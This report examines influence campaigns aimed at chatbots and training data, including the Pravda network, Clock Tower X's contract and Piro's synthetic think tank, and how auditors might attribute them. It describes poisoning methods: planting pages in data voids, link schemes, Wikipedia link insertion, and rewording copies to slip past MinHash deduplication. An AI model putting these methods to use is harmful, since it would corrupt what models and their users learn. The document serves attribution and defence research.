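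Both men could be on one list because *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (Council of the European Union, 2024) allows governments to bar people from entering the EU for supporting, benefitting from or facilitating Russian policy, as well as for being responsible for it. The Council may have had secret evidence about Shevchenko, but the listing adds political weight to the earlier findings without adding public proof.

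There is therefore strong evidence that TigerWeb built and ran much of the network, and strong evidence of coordination within it. Russia's role seems plausibly "encouraged" or "shaped" on the spectrum, because the network turned to the war the day after Russia invaded Ukraine and its founder had ties to officials. None of the published evidence shows that Moscow coordinated or ordered the work.

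### False flags and shared contractors

A false flag is a campaign that its operators disguise as someone else's. In 2026, VIGINUM documented one that it named Rokh Solis. Before France's municipal elections that March, a group of websites attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise. One site presented some of the party's candidates as the best choice for Muslims who wanted religious law. A second used the name of a dissolved Islamist group to praise the first, while a third, supposedly from a Catholic nationalist association, warned the public about it. An investigator who relied only on the messages could have blamed two opposing French movements for what was probably a single operation.

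The technical evidence suggested that the operators were foreign. Four of the sites, including the one with the candidate list, were created within ten days of one another and shared a server address. One operator had apparently uploaded a screenshot of their own desktop by mistake, and the date on it was in a format unusual in France. VIGINUM also found Hebrew characters in one site's metadata and traced a TikTok account to Israel. Such clues can be planted, so an investigator should give more weight to mistakes that would be hard to stage.

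VIGINUM concluded that a private Israeli outfit called Blackcore was probably behind the campaign, but couldn't establish the operators' exact role. Identifying Blackcore wouldn't reveal its client, if it had one. The campaign met all four of VIGINUM's criteria without evidence that a government had ordered it.

Shared contractors can also make separate campaigns look like one. Some of the fake Facebook accounts that promoted Rokh Solis may have taken part in other foreign operations. The same client could have been behind them all, or several clients could have bought from the same supplier. TigerWeb also builds websites for restaurants, clinics and transport firms, so its logo identifies a site's developer but not necessarily who commissioned it. The similarities between Portal Kombat and Inforos could also come from a shared supplier or copied methods.

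### When the state signs its name

When a state openly runs a media outlet, it is usually clear who is responsible for what the outlet publishes. RT published its false story about Ukrainian biological laboratories under its own name, so an investigator can place the story near the top of the spectrum without examining any servers. Investigators may still need to attribute unlabelled copies, such as the sites RT used to get around the EU ban. More than 85% of visits to those sites came from EU countries, which suggests that they reached the people the ban was meant to protect. But neither RT's name nor its visitor numbers can establish whether RT also wanted language models to learn from its articles.

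Even a perfect attribution of a covert network can leave its intended audience uncertain. If a contract between a Russian ministry and TigerWeb became public, it could be enough to reclassify Portal Kombat as "ordered" and establish who was behind the sites and who coordinated them. But unless the contract named the intended readers, an auditor would still need other evidence, such as the design of the pages, to work out whether the sites were meant for people or machines.

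## How to recognise material made for crawlers rather than people

Spammers have been writing pages for machines since the 1990s. Web spam is text, links or whole sites built to make a search engine rank a page higher than readers think it deserves. A spammer might hide the words "cheap flights" 500 times in white text on a white background, or set up thousands of sites that link to one another. Engineers found ways to detect spam long before anyone trained a chatbot, and developers still use some of these methods to clean training corpora. The methods are good at finding text that software generated or copied, which isn't the same as text meant for crawlers.

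### Detecting web spam

In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Dennis Fetterly, Mark Manasse and Marc Najork of Microsoft looked for spam among statistical outliers. Across millions of crawled pages, they measured features that a spammer might not think to disguise, including the length of a site's name, the number of site names at one server address, the number of links on a page, how much a page's text changed from week to week, and how much page length varied within a site. For most of the web, measures such as the number of links followed a smooth curve. Most of the pages they inspected far from the curve were spam. For example, a program that fills in a template produces pages of nearly equal length, while a site with human writers has both long and short pages.

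Weather sites and shop catalogues also use templates, so an outlier isn't always spam. The method can miss spam that copies real news articles, because the copies vary in length as much as the originals do.

Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen used links instead, in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). They assumed that good sites seldom link to spam. People check a small number of sites by hand, and trust then spreads from those sites along their links:

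t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t is the list of trust scores, and T divides each page's trust equally among the pages it links to. The list d gives starting trust only to the hand-checked pages. The number α, usually 0.85, is the share of trust that passes along links.

Suppose a web has four pages, and somebody has checked only one of them, a newspaper. A spammer links to a blog from a spam page, and later posts a comment on the blog linking back.

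| Page | Links to | Trust before the comment | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | University, blog | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| University | Newspaper | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Blog | Newspaper, then also the spam page | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Spam page | Blog | 0 | 0.12 |

At first the spam page has a score of zero, however many other pages it links to, because no trusted page links to it. After the comment, it receives half of what the blog passes on, or 0.85 × 0.28 / 2 = 0.12. A real blog has many more links, so each would pass on less, but the example shows why spammers want links from respected sites.

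In the 1990s, Andrei Broder developed a way to find near-duplicate documents by comparing their overlapping word sequences. The similarity of two documents is the number of sequences found in both, divided by the number found in either. A 100-word passage has 96 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 sequences, a similarity of 0.90. Changing five well-spaced words alters 25, and the similarity falls to 71/121, or 0.59.

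Nobody can compare every pair among billions of documents, so developers compare short numerical fingerprints. FineWeb's developers gave each document 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance of a match is almost 100% for the passage with one changed word, but under 20% for the passage with five. Anyone who uses a language model to lightly reword each copy can therefore get most copies past this filter. A translation shares no word sequences with the original, so the filter won't match the two.

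### What today's corpus filters kept

AI developers still screen for outliers with simple rules, such as Dolma 3's limits on page length, symbols and repetition. Near-duplicate detection is also standard. TrustRank has no close equivalent. Common Crawl's crawler gives priority to pages on frequently linked domains (Mozilla Foundation, 2024), but it ranks sites by how few links separate them from the rest of the web, and nobody checks a set of trusted sites first. A publisher who arranges enough links can therefore get more pages crawled, even if the links come from junk sites.

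Quality classifiers replace some of what TrustRank did. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to prefer pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages Reddit users had linked to. Such a classifier judges a page by its writing instead of by the sites that link to it, and fluent text, which was expensive to produce in 2004, now costs almost nothing.

### Signs of publishing for machines, and how common they are

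An auditor can also look for signs that a publisher made material for crawlers. A sign is useful only if it is rare on ordinary sites, and many ordinary businesses now want chatbots to mention them.

Cloaking means sending a crawler a different page from the one people see. An auditor can test for it by requesting a page twice, once as a normal browser and once under a crawler's name, though a careful site will also check the address a request comes from. Shi and colleagues define the gap for a page w as

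Δ(w) = ext(w) \ vis(w)

or everything that software can extract from the page minus everything a person can see. Ordinary pages have a small gap, because they contain things like image descriptions for blind readers. A large one can be innocent too. Many newspapers let Google's crawler read articles that they hide from people without a subscription. Deceptive cloaking is common in some trades. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, in *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), found it in 11.7% of Google results for search terms that attract spammers, such as luxury goods and weight-loss pills.

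How the crawler and human versions of a page differ is therefore more informative than the fact that they differ. A political claim shown only to crawlers would be strong evidence of an attempt to influence machines. Sending it to GPTBot but not to OAI-SearchBot would also suggest that the target was training rather than search. Most publishers of state propaganda have no need to do this, because they are happy for people to read it.

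A sitemap is almost worthless as evidence that a site was made for crawlers, because WordPress, which runs a large share of all websites, has created sitemaps automatically since 2020. A robots.txt file that allows AI crawlers isn't much better, because crawlers are allowed by default. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025), a study of the most popular sites worldwide, found that high-quality news sites were increasingly blocking AI crawlers, leaving hyperpartisan sites over-represented. Partisan sites are therefore typically open to crawlers, even when their owners have never thought about AI models.

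Explicitly allowing an AI crawler takes more effort than leaving the default in place, but marketers recommend that too. Common Crawl has published a guide to being visible to AI, and *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes automating the checks. The network service that delivers a site's pages may be blocking Common Crawl's crawler without the owner's knowledge, which is one reason to check. An owner who finds and removes such a block has clearly thought about crawlers, but the motive may be purely commercial.

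A more specific sign is an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide to a site for language models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024, mainly for models that read a site while answering a question. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) counted 584,107 of them. Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the September crawl covered 40.4 million hosts, which suggests that roughly 1.4% of sites have one. The estimate is rough because the counts come from different months and one site can have several files.

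If half of all sites built to influence models had an llms.txt file, compared with 1.4% of ordinary sites, finding one would favour deliberate targeting by about 35 to 1. But an auditor should compare a new site built by a marketing agency with other new sites of that kind. If 30% of those have the file, the ratio falls below 2 to 1. Plugins also produce two-thirds of these files, so an owner may have one without asking for it. An auditor shouldn't count the sitemap and the llms.txt file as separate clues if the same plugin made both.

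Bulk machine translation can suggest that a site was made for crawlers, especially if the site has few readers in the target languages, but it is also very common. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues collected billions of sentences that appear online in more than one language and found that 57.1% existed in at least three. The poor quality of these translations suggested that machines had made most of them. Much of the material was low-quality English text, which publishers had probably translated to earn money from advertising. That motive is a less likely explanation when a site's owner sells no advertising, though the owner may still hope for human readers.

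Publishers can also place text in sources that developers and search engines favour, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Companies do this too. Piro, an American marketing firm, advertises that it maps "every surface the models read", including Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts and product reviews, and scores each by its effect on AI answers. A search specialist at another agency told Digiday, a trade publication, that clients are "getting pressure from their board to be more visible in AI search".

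Google's rule against "scaled content abuse" covers many pages generated "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users", whether people or software wrote them. Google can count a site's pages and judge how useful they are, but it has to infer their purpose, just as an auditor does. Its conclusion that a site broke the rule is therefore not independent evidence of what the publisher wanted. The rule is also about search rankings, so breaking it wouldn't show that a publisher was targeting a training corpus.

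Changes to a site over time may reveal more than most of these signs, which describe it at one moment. Suppose a state outlet keeps its paywall for readers but opens its archive to GPTBot the week after OpenAI announces a new model. Neither an advertiser's motives nor a default setting would explain that change.

### State media and link schemes in search results

States were reaching people through search engines before chatbots became popular. For *Winning the Web* (2022), Brandt, Schafer and colleagues searched Google, Bing and YouTube every day for 120 days for 12 terms related to Xinjiang and Covid-19. At least one Chinese state outlet appeared in the top ten results for "Xinjiang" on 88% of days in news searches and 98% of days on YouTube.

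These results show that state media ranked well, but not that anyone had manipulated the rankings. State outlets publish constantly about Xinjiang, in English and without a paywall, and search engines tend to rank recent material that matches the query higher. An outlet writing only for human readers could rank just as well.

Williams and Carley found better evidence of manipulation in *Search Engine Manipulation to Spread Pro-Kremlin Propaganda* (2023). They compared links to real think tanks with links to Kremlin-linked "pseudo" think tanks, which publish for Western audiences. A network of low-quality websites had produced millions of links to the pseudo think tanks. Human readers have little use for millions of links on junk sites, so the links' likely purpose was to influence a ranking algorithm. The effort doesn't seem to have worked very well, since Google appeared to be penalising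 the sites.

The study appeared in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT was released, so the links were almost certainly built for search engines. They could still affect AI models, because chatbots may rely on search rankings and Common Crawl's crawler favours well-linked domains, but any such effect was probably incidental.

Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines* describes a more selective technique, the systematic insertion of links to Pravda network sites into Wikipedia articles, which VIGINUM documented. Wikipedia marks its outgoing links so that search engines needn't count them, which reduces their value for ranking. But people can still follow the links, crawlers can discover new pages through them, and a citation can make a site look respectable. Unlike most websites, Wikipedia has a public edit history that lets an auditor see when each link was added and by which account, though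 not which of these benefits the editor wanted.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, distinguishes direct attempts to corrupt AI systems from false stories that reach them as an unintended consequence of spreading widely. Stories from the Russian operation Storm-1516, for example, pass through so many sites that they eventually appear in search results and chatbots' answers.

### Data voids

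Planted pages are most likely to have an effect in a data void, a subject on which little reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 and developed the idea with the researcher danah boyd. Ten planted articles are negligible among 10,000 reports about a war, but they make up 83% of the pages about an incident that only two other pages mention.

Some data voids open by accident. After a shooting in a small town, thousands of people search for a name that hardly anyone had written about the day before, and whoever publishes first fills the results. The void closes within hours or days as reporters cover the story. Censorship and paywalls can leave longer-lasting voids, particularly in languages with little text online.

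Propagandists can also create a void by inventing a term or an event. They publish many pages using the new phrase, then get people to search for it, for example by having a commentator say it on television. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of "crisis actor", a phrase that conspiracy theorists used to claim that survivors of shootings were performers. Journalists seldom write about a phrase before it spreads, so people who look it up early find mostly the inventors' pages. *Winning the Web* describes a similar case. Chinese officials had suggested that Covid-19 came from Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory, and searches for "Fort Detrick" often returned Chinese state media.

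Propagandists can attach an invented detail to a real event. In November 2025, Ukrainian investigators searched the home of Timur Mindich, a friend of President Zelensky. A Pravda network site then claimed that they had found jewels stolen from the Louvre. The search received wide coverage, but no reputable outlet mentioned jewels, so little besides propaganda covered that point. When Andreyeva asked about the story in Russian, the AI search engine Perplexity confirmed it, citing pro-Kremlin sites. A week later, it described the claim as an unverified rumour.

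Pages planted to influence live search need to be online only while the void lasts, and later corrections can displace them. A model trained on a crawl from that period could retain the false story after reporters had corrected it, unless the corpus also included the corrections. Targeting training data is less predictable, because the publisher doesn't know when a developer will collect the text or which pages will survive filtering. A burst of articles about a breaking story fits live search better, while pages about an obscure subject that stay online for years could be aimed at either.

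### A contract to influence chatbots

A document that states why a page was made can show whether it was meant for crawlers, even when the page's design doesn't. The United States requires people who do political work there for foreign governments to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act and file their contracts. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, a firm owned by Donald Trump's 2020 campaign manager, Brad Parscale, registered for work on behalf of Israel. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) valued the contract at $6 million until the end of that year.

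In a contract quoted by Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, the firm agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This is deliberate shaping under the definition used here, because influencing chatbot answers is one of the stated aims. Parscale also confirmed this aim to reporters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. He argued that getting accurate information into AI systems was ethical and that the firm had disclosed its work.

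Most of the contract was about reaching people rather than crawlers. At least 80% of the content had to suit young adults on services such as TikTok and YouTube, and the firm promised 50 million impressions a month. The firm would also promote Israel's message through Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. The *Washington Examiner* reports that the contract measured success partly by "sentiment movement" among the people reached.

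Later coverage often ties the whole cost to chatbots, but the contract update that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June doesn't show how much Israel spent on AI work. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the websites as part of a $46.5 million contract to influence chatbots. The update lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October, each labelled only "Digital Advertising" and together totalling $31.5 million, about two-thirds of the contract. It describes a campaign against antisemitism and doesn't mention GPT or chatbots, though some of the advertising money may have gone to work on AI.

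Drop Site also reports that most of the websites get only a few hundred visitors a month, and cites this as evidence that they were made for machines. This is weak evidence, since people may just not have been interested. The *Washington Examiner* found that Clock Tower's YouTube and Rumble channels had attracted few viewers too, but that doesn't show that the firm made those videos for crawlers. The contract is much better evidence of whom the websites were for.

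"GPT framing results" could refer to training or live search, but other evidence favours live search. The contract included monthly search-engine optimisation and the use of Market Brew, software that predicts how search engines will rank a page. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, says in Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) that the aim is to structure information so that AI systems are "more likely to retrieve it when someone asks a question". The team built an imitation AI platform, tested which content it picked up, and found that factual, well-sourced and tightly organised pages did best.

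Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the Drop Site investigation, reports that Common Crawl began archiving the sites early in 2026. Common Crawl also archives tens of millions of sites whose owners have no plan to influence models. Responsible Statecraft later wrote that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on the sites' data. Neither a copy in Common Crawl nor a chatbot's citation of a page it has just fetched can establish that a model was trained on the sites.

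There is little evidence of how well the campaign worked. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but wouldn't release data, and a contractor hoping for a renewal has an incentive to sound optimistic. ChatGPT cited none of the sites when Axios asked it about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of them. The *Washington Examiner* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found no citations either. In July, however, Drop Site found Perplexity and Copilot citing the sites. The campaign therefore reached some answers through live search, but a few chosen questions can't show how often.

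Very few campaigns provide examples of text whose purpose is already known, so the filings could also help auditors test detectors. The U.S. Department of Justice's index lists more than 30 sets of Clock Tower's "informational materials" from late May to early August 2026, each with dated copies of what the firm distributed. Researchers could use the website articles to test whether a detector can tell text documented as aimed at machines from ordinary advocacy.

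### A think tank whose purpose must be inferred

Israel paid Piro, a firm that sells AI visibility and runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy website. The site published 124 reports in nine days (Wullman, *124 reports in nine days*, 2026). 404 Media found that it had an llms.txt file, headlines phrased as questions, and articles without bylines (*Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*). Detection software classified all three articles tested as written entirely by AI.

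Each of these has an ordinary explanation. Marketers have long used questions as headlines because people type questions into search engines. AI-written text is cheap, which would appeal to a contractor whatever the audience. The strongest evidence comes from Piro's business, which promotes a service called "AI Story Optimization" and whose co-founder has described working out how models "discover, evaluate, and synthesize information".

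Piro's foreign-agent filing is less explicit about influencing chatbots than Clock Tower's contract. It describes materials "intended to educate the U.S. public", and a $900,000 invoice covers audience research, scriptwriting and distribution on digital and social media. The evidence that Piro wanted to influence chatbots is still strong, because it sells that service and built a site suited to it. Live search is again the more likely target, since Piro's advertising is about whether a model will "cite you". Piro also describes its audience as both the AI system and the person who reads the answer, so it would be inaccurate to classify the campaign as aimed at only one of them.

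### Public remarks and leaked plans

John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow, was more explicit about training. In January 2025 he spoke of influencing "the training and the future AI" and told his audience that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is good evidence that the idea was circulating among pro-Kremlin propagandists by then. But Dougan was promoting a strategy to a sympathetic audience and had reason to exaggerate its power. He is known mainly for fake American local-news sites, so his remarks can't establish why someone else built the Pravda network.

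Leaked plans avoid one problem with public remarks, because they weren't written for outsiders to read. In September 2024, when the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains used by the Doppelgänger operation, it published internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind the operation. One plan for influencing the 2024 American election doesn't list language models among its target audiences, which include residents of swing states, American Jews, and gamers who use Reddit and the message board 4chan.

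The company needed to impress its funders. According to another leaked document, its "digital army" posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the company inflated its importance and even presented Western exposés of its work as proof of success. The files are therefore more reliable about whom the company was trying to reach than about how many people it influenced.

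RRN, one of Doppelgänger's sites, has many pages in Common Crawl. These pages are better explained as propaganda written for people and incidentally collected by a crawler than as an attempt to get into training data, because the targets in the published plans are voters and social media users. A later plan might have added AI models, but none has appeared.

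## Is the Pravda network aimed at training data?

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected case of deliberate shaping, and the suspicion comes mainly from the American Sunlight Project. In February 2025 the group concluded that the network's most likely audience was "not human users, but automated ones". It was more cautious about language models, writing that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood them. It offered three explanations, which could all be true at once:

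- LLM grooming: the operators publish in bulk so that crawlers collect the text and models repeat it.
- Mass saturation: the operators put so much pro-Russian text online that people are more likely to come across it, either on the network's own sites or in secondary sources that quote them.
- Repetition: people who see the same claim in several places are more likely to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

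Only the first explanation requires a machine audience. The group's "automated" users also include search-engine crawlers, so even if the group is right that the network targets machines, the target may not be training data.

Its argument for LLM grooming depends mainly on these observations:

- The network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year.
- Its sites have no search function, and scrolling often fails.
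- The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average.
- The network's Telegram channels had a median of eight subscribers.
- The network launched in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT.
- Its operators optimised the sites for search engines.

### An estimate from ten sites

The group picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours. The counts ranged from 3 on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site, and came to 2,134 in all. Scaling this up to 97 sites and a full year gives

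(2,134 / 10) × 97 × 182.5 ≈ 3.8 million

which is slightly above the "more than 3.6 million" that the group reported. The Serbian-language site supplied over half the sample, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million. But the sample also missed the busiest site the group mentions, the one for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. That is more than all ten sampled sites together.

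Later counts suggest that the estimate was about right. The Finnish company CheckFirst found the interface that the sites use to load their articles and counted the articles through it. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* put the total at 3.7 million in April 2025. That November, *Link by link* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put it at about 6 million. If both counts cover the same sites, the network added some 2.3 million articles in seven months, a rate of almost 4 million a year.

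The Pravda network publishes a large volume of articles, but that is weak evidence of its purpose. Software copies and translates everything on the sites, so publishing another thousand articles costs almost nothing. An operator targeting training data would publish in bulk, but so would an operator trying to fill search results or a contractor paid by the article.

The distribution of articles by country is more informative. In April 2025 the largest totals were for France (394,400), Germany (376,700), Ukraine (270,300), Moldova (244,700) and Serbia (228,900). The main English site had 257,800. English dominates most training corpora, so someone trying to influence models in general would probably have started with English. The list looks more like a set of countries where Russia wants to influence politics. This doesn't rule out models as a target, because planted text has less competition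 in smaller languages.

The American Sunlight Project also noticed that the network duplicates its own articles. Most of its sites offer an English version, and the same English article can appear on dozens of them. The sites for North Korea and Syria, for example, had identical front pages. Duplication is a poor way to give a claim more weight in a training corpus, because a developer who removes duplicates within each crawl, as FineWeb's did, would keep one copy and discard most of the others. Translations would survive, so publishing in many languages would serve this purpose better.

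### Pages that are awkward to read

Besides the missing search function, the group found crude menus, overlapping photos and videos, and home pages that stopped loading after a few articles. Several sites spelled BRICS, the bloc that includes Brazil and Russia, as "BRIKS", an error that comes from the Russian spelling. RT's sites, by contrast, have clear layouts and a working search function. The group argued that operators who wanted human readers would have built better sites.

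The missing search box and broken scrolling are evidence that the operators cared little about readers' comfort, but they don't show that the sites were built for crawlers. A crawler that follows a sitemap doesn't need a search box, and it gains nothing from broken scrolling. A small firm running 97 sites by script may never look at most of them, and a contractor paid by the article or by the site would have no reason to fix the scrolling.

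RT is also a poor comparison, because it is an international broadcaster with a state budget. A better comparison would be the automated news sites that TigerWeb, the web developer behind the Pravda network, had been involved with for about a decade. Anyone could check the Internet Archive for copies of those sites from before 2022. If they also lack a search function and scroll badly, the operators didn't adopt those features for language models.

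The operators did some work for human visitors. DFRLab found that dnr-news.ru, a related site about the Donetsk region, reappeared in 2022 with a modern theme and began naming two editors on its "About Us" page in 2024. Named editors mainly help reassure people deciding whether to trust a site.

What the operators chose to maintain is stronger evidence for the group's argument. They reorganised the network's web addresses several times, brought most of the sites under one domain, and added the English versions, but did not fix the scrolling. The group thinks the changes made it easier to automate copying and translation. The operators evidently prioritised distributing the content over making it easy to read, as one would expect if machines were the audience.

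They also built sites with few plausible readers. Hardly anyone in North Korea can open a foreign website, and the Basque site didn't appear to carry any news specific to Basque communities. The group suggests that sites about countries friendly to Russia might exist to spread news about those countries elsewhere. Somebody may also have wanted to report a long list of countries and languages to a client. Either explanation seems at least as likely as an attempt to train a model in Basque.

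### Few readers, or few readers on new sites

The 955 visits are the most quoted figure in the debate, but they come from one of the network's newest sites. DFRLab first saw the American site on 4 November 2024, so December was its first full month. VIGINUM's traffic estimates for older sites in November 2023 ranged from 10,700 visits on the French site to 55,000 on the Spanish one, and averaged about 31,000. That average is small for a site publishing hundreds of articles a day, but it is more than 30 times the American site's figure.

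Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* later applied the figure to the wrong site, giving 955 as the monthly number of visitors to pravda-en.com, the network's original English site. VIGINUM's figure for that site was 36,700 visits.

The network's social media audience was even smaller. Of its 67 Telegram channels, only eight had more than 30 subscribers, and the largest had 864. Its 12 working X accounts had a median of 20 followers, and all of them followed one another. Its reach on X was limited partly by suspensions, since another 29 accounts had been suspended or otherwise disabled.

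Low audience numbers can mean that the operators didn't want readers or that they failed to attract them. The network's social media accounts suggest that they failed, because an operator interested only in crawlers would have little reason to open 67 Telegram channels and at least 41 X accounts, or to start on Bluesky. Other campaigns have also failed to attract an audience, such as Clock Tower with its video channels.

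The weak point in this explanation is that the network kept growing. We might expect an operator who wanted direct readers and got almost none to stop or change the product. But continuing cost little, and a client might have been satisfied with the number of articles. The operators may also have been reaching people indirectly, through writers who cited the articles.

### Which launch came after ChatGPT?

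Sources disagree about when the network began, mostly because they count different sites as part of it. The American Sunlight Project gives February 2023 in its main argument and "early 2022" in a footnote. ISD gives 2014. Most of the dates below come from VIGINUM and DFRLab.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Yevgeny Shevchenko, TigerWeb's founder, helps create a Crimean news aggregator |
| March 2013 | Registration of the oldest site in VIGINUM's list |
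| March 2014 | Earliest articles that DFRLab found on crimea-news.com |
| April 2022 | Registration of the first of 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine |
| November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT |
| 22 February 2023 | Registration of pravda-de.com, the German site |
| 23 June 2023 | First article on pravda-de.com |
| 24 June 2023 | Registration of the French, Polish, Spanish and English sites |

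The Pravda sites in the table launched after ChatGPT, but they belong to a much older network. Even for those sites, the timing is weak evidence that they were aimed at training data, because everything launched in 2023 came after ChatGPT. The war could also explain the timing, since the first five Pravda sites targeted Western countries that supported Ukraine and continued an expansion that had begun in April 2022 with the sites for Ukrainian cities.

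Evading sanctions is another possible motive, which the American Sunlight Project's three explanations leave out. The EU began banning Russian state media in March 2022. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the network's five main sources are TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and RT, several of which are under EU restrictions. Copying their articles to other domains makes the text available again to readers in the EU. This motive requires human readers, but it doesn't rule out a machine audience.

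The long history of similar sites is stronger evidence against the claim that the network was built for language models. The older sites also copied their material and had a separate edition for each place. VIGINUM describes their content as mostly apolitical, such as sports results, festivals and official announcements. The method was therefore in use years before there were chatbots to influence, and the war changed the content.

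The operators could still have adopted a new purpose later, and the best place to look for one is the changes they made after 2023. The biggest were expanding to more than 80 countries and regions and adding English versions. They did both when chatbots were already popular.

But many launches also followed election calendars. New domains appeared in April 2024 before the European Parliament elections, in late July before Georgia's October election, and the day before the American presidential election. A site launched weeks before a vote is too late to influence it through training, but it could reach voters directly or through live search. The American site probably launched too late to do either.

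DFRLab also found bursts of publishing around news events, such as the arrest of Telegram's chief executive in France in August 2024. These bursts are less informative than the launches, because a site that copies other outlets will publish more whenever those outlets do, without anyone deciding to.

### Optimised for search

The American Sunlight Project treats search optimisation as evidence that the network was trying to reach machines. VIGINUM, which documented the optimisation, described it as one of several ways "to reach a wide audience". Both can be right, because optimising pages for search engines also helps people find them.

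In VIGINUM's tests, the network's French site didn't appear among the first results for general searches such as "France Ukraine". It did well on narrow searches tied to the news, where few other pages compete, and in October 2023 it was Google's top result for "leader palestine syndicate". The network's pages also have tags that tell search engines where to find the same page in other languages, so they can send a French user to the French version. These tags have no obvious use in a training corpus, since extraction software keeps the article's text and discards most of the code around it.

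The evidence that the network targets machines is therefore strongest for search engines. Chatbots that search the web could also find pages that rank well, whether or not the operators intended this.

A story from February 2026 fits an attempt to influence search results much better than an attempt to influence training data. Twenty of the network's sites and nine Telegram channels reported that President Zelensky had told Belgium's prime minister in a phone call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". They credited a local Belgian radio station that mainly covers entertainment. DFRLab found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that reported the call, and thinks it probably never happened. For a few days, anyone who looked it up, or asked a chatbot to, would have found little except the network's version. The articles appeared mostly in French and English, with others in nine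 more languages, and DFRLab took the languages as a sign that the network was targeting EU countries.

### Who links to the network?

ISD found 919 outside sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. It reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. On 81% of those pages, including some on the sites of *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Writers explained on only 3% of the pages that the article came from a Russia-aligned operation.

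These links show that people read the articles, even though few visit the sites' front pages. About 40% of the linking pages had Russia or Ukraine in their headlines, and ISD thinks the writers found the articles while looking for sources on those subjects. This is good evidence that mass saturation works to some extent, but only weak evidence of what the operators wanted, because nearly all the linking sites belonged to other people. ISD started from pages with a link, so its study can't show how often writers came across the network and rejected it.

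Links make a page more likely to rank well in search and also raise a site's priority for Common Crawl's crawler. They could increase the network's influence through either route, so they don't help determine which one the operators wanted.

Links to the network on Wikipedia raise a similar problem. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 of them in 44 language editions. If the operators had placed most of these links to influence chatbots, many would probably be in English. English Wikipedia had 133, while the Russian and Ukrainian editions together had 1,502, or 79% of the total. The most frequently linked site was crimea-news.com, which had been publishing since 2014.

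DFRLab writes that the pattern suggests somebody used these sources strategically to shape the record of the war. But it also found that Ukrainian Wikipedia articles with these links often documented Russian military losses, which a pro-Russian operator would hardly want to publicise. This suggests a more ordinary explanation for many of the links. Editors looking for a source on a local event may have cited a page that came up in a search.

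Some of the links look more deliberate. In December 2023 a French Wikipedia user added links to two pravda-fr.com articles to a page on the Red Sea crisis, the day after the page was created. VIGINUM named the account but not the person behind it. To tell campaigners from careless editors, an auditor would need to search the edit histories for accounts that mainly add links to the network. Even if the auditor proved there was a campaign, its target would still be uncertain, because readers, search engines and AI developers all use Wikipedia's text.

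DFRLab found links to the network in 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts on X. Most of these notes cited the network to debunk a claim, so a raw count of links can include links from its critics.

### The crawler settings

DFRLab later found that the English site's robots.txt file and sitemap make its pages easy to collect, which, as it noted, helps explain why Common Crawl archived so many of them. But these settings are too common on ordinary websites to be evidence that the network is aimed at training data.

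The settings also serve both search engines and training crawlers, and DFRLab doesn't report any rule that treats the two differently. Older versions of the robots.txt file could show whether the operators changed their rules after AI companies began publishing the names of their crawlers.

### Who now holds which view

Several organisations now state the conclusion more confidently than the American Sunlight Project did. In April 2026 DFRLab opened its audit of Common Crawl by writing that the network is "almost certainly intended to shape the responses" of certain language models. The audit measures what a crawler collected and what one model had memorised, and the earlier investigations it cites are mainly about chatbots repeating or citing the network's claims. None of this is direct evidence of what the operators wanted, and "almost certainly" is too strong for it. "Shape the responses"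 also covers influence through live search as well as training.

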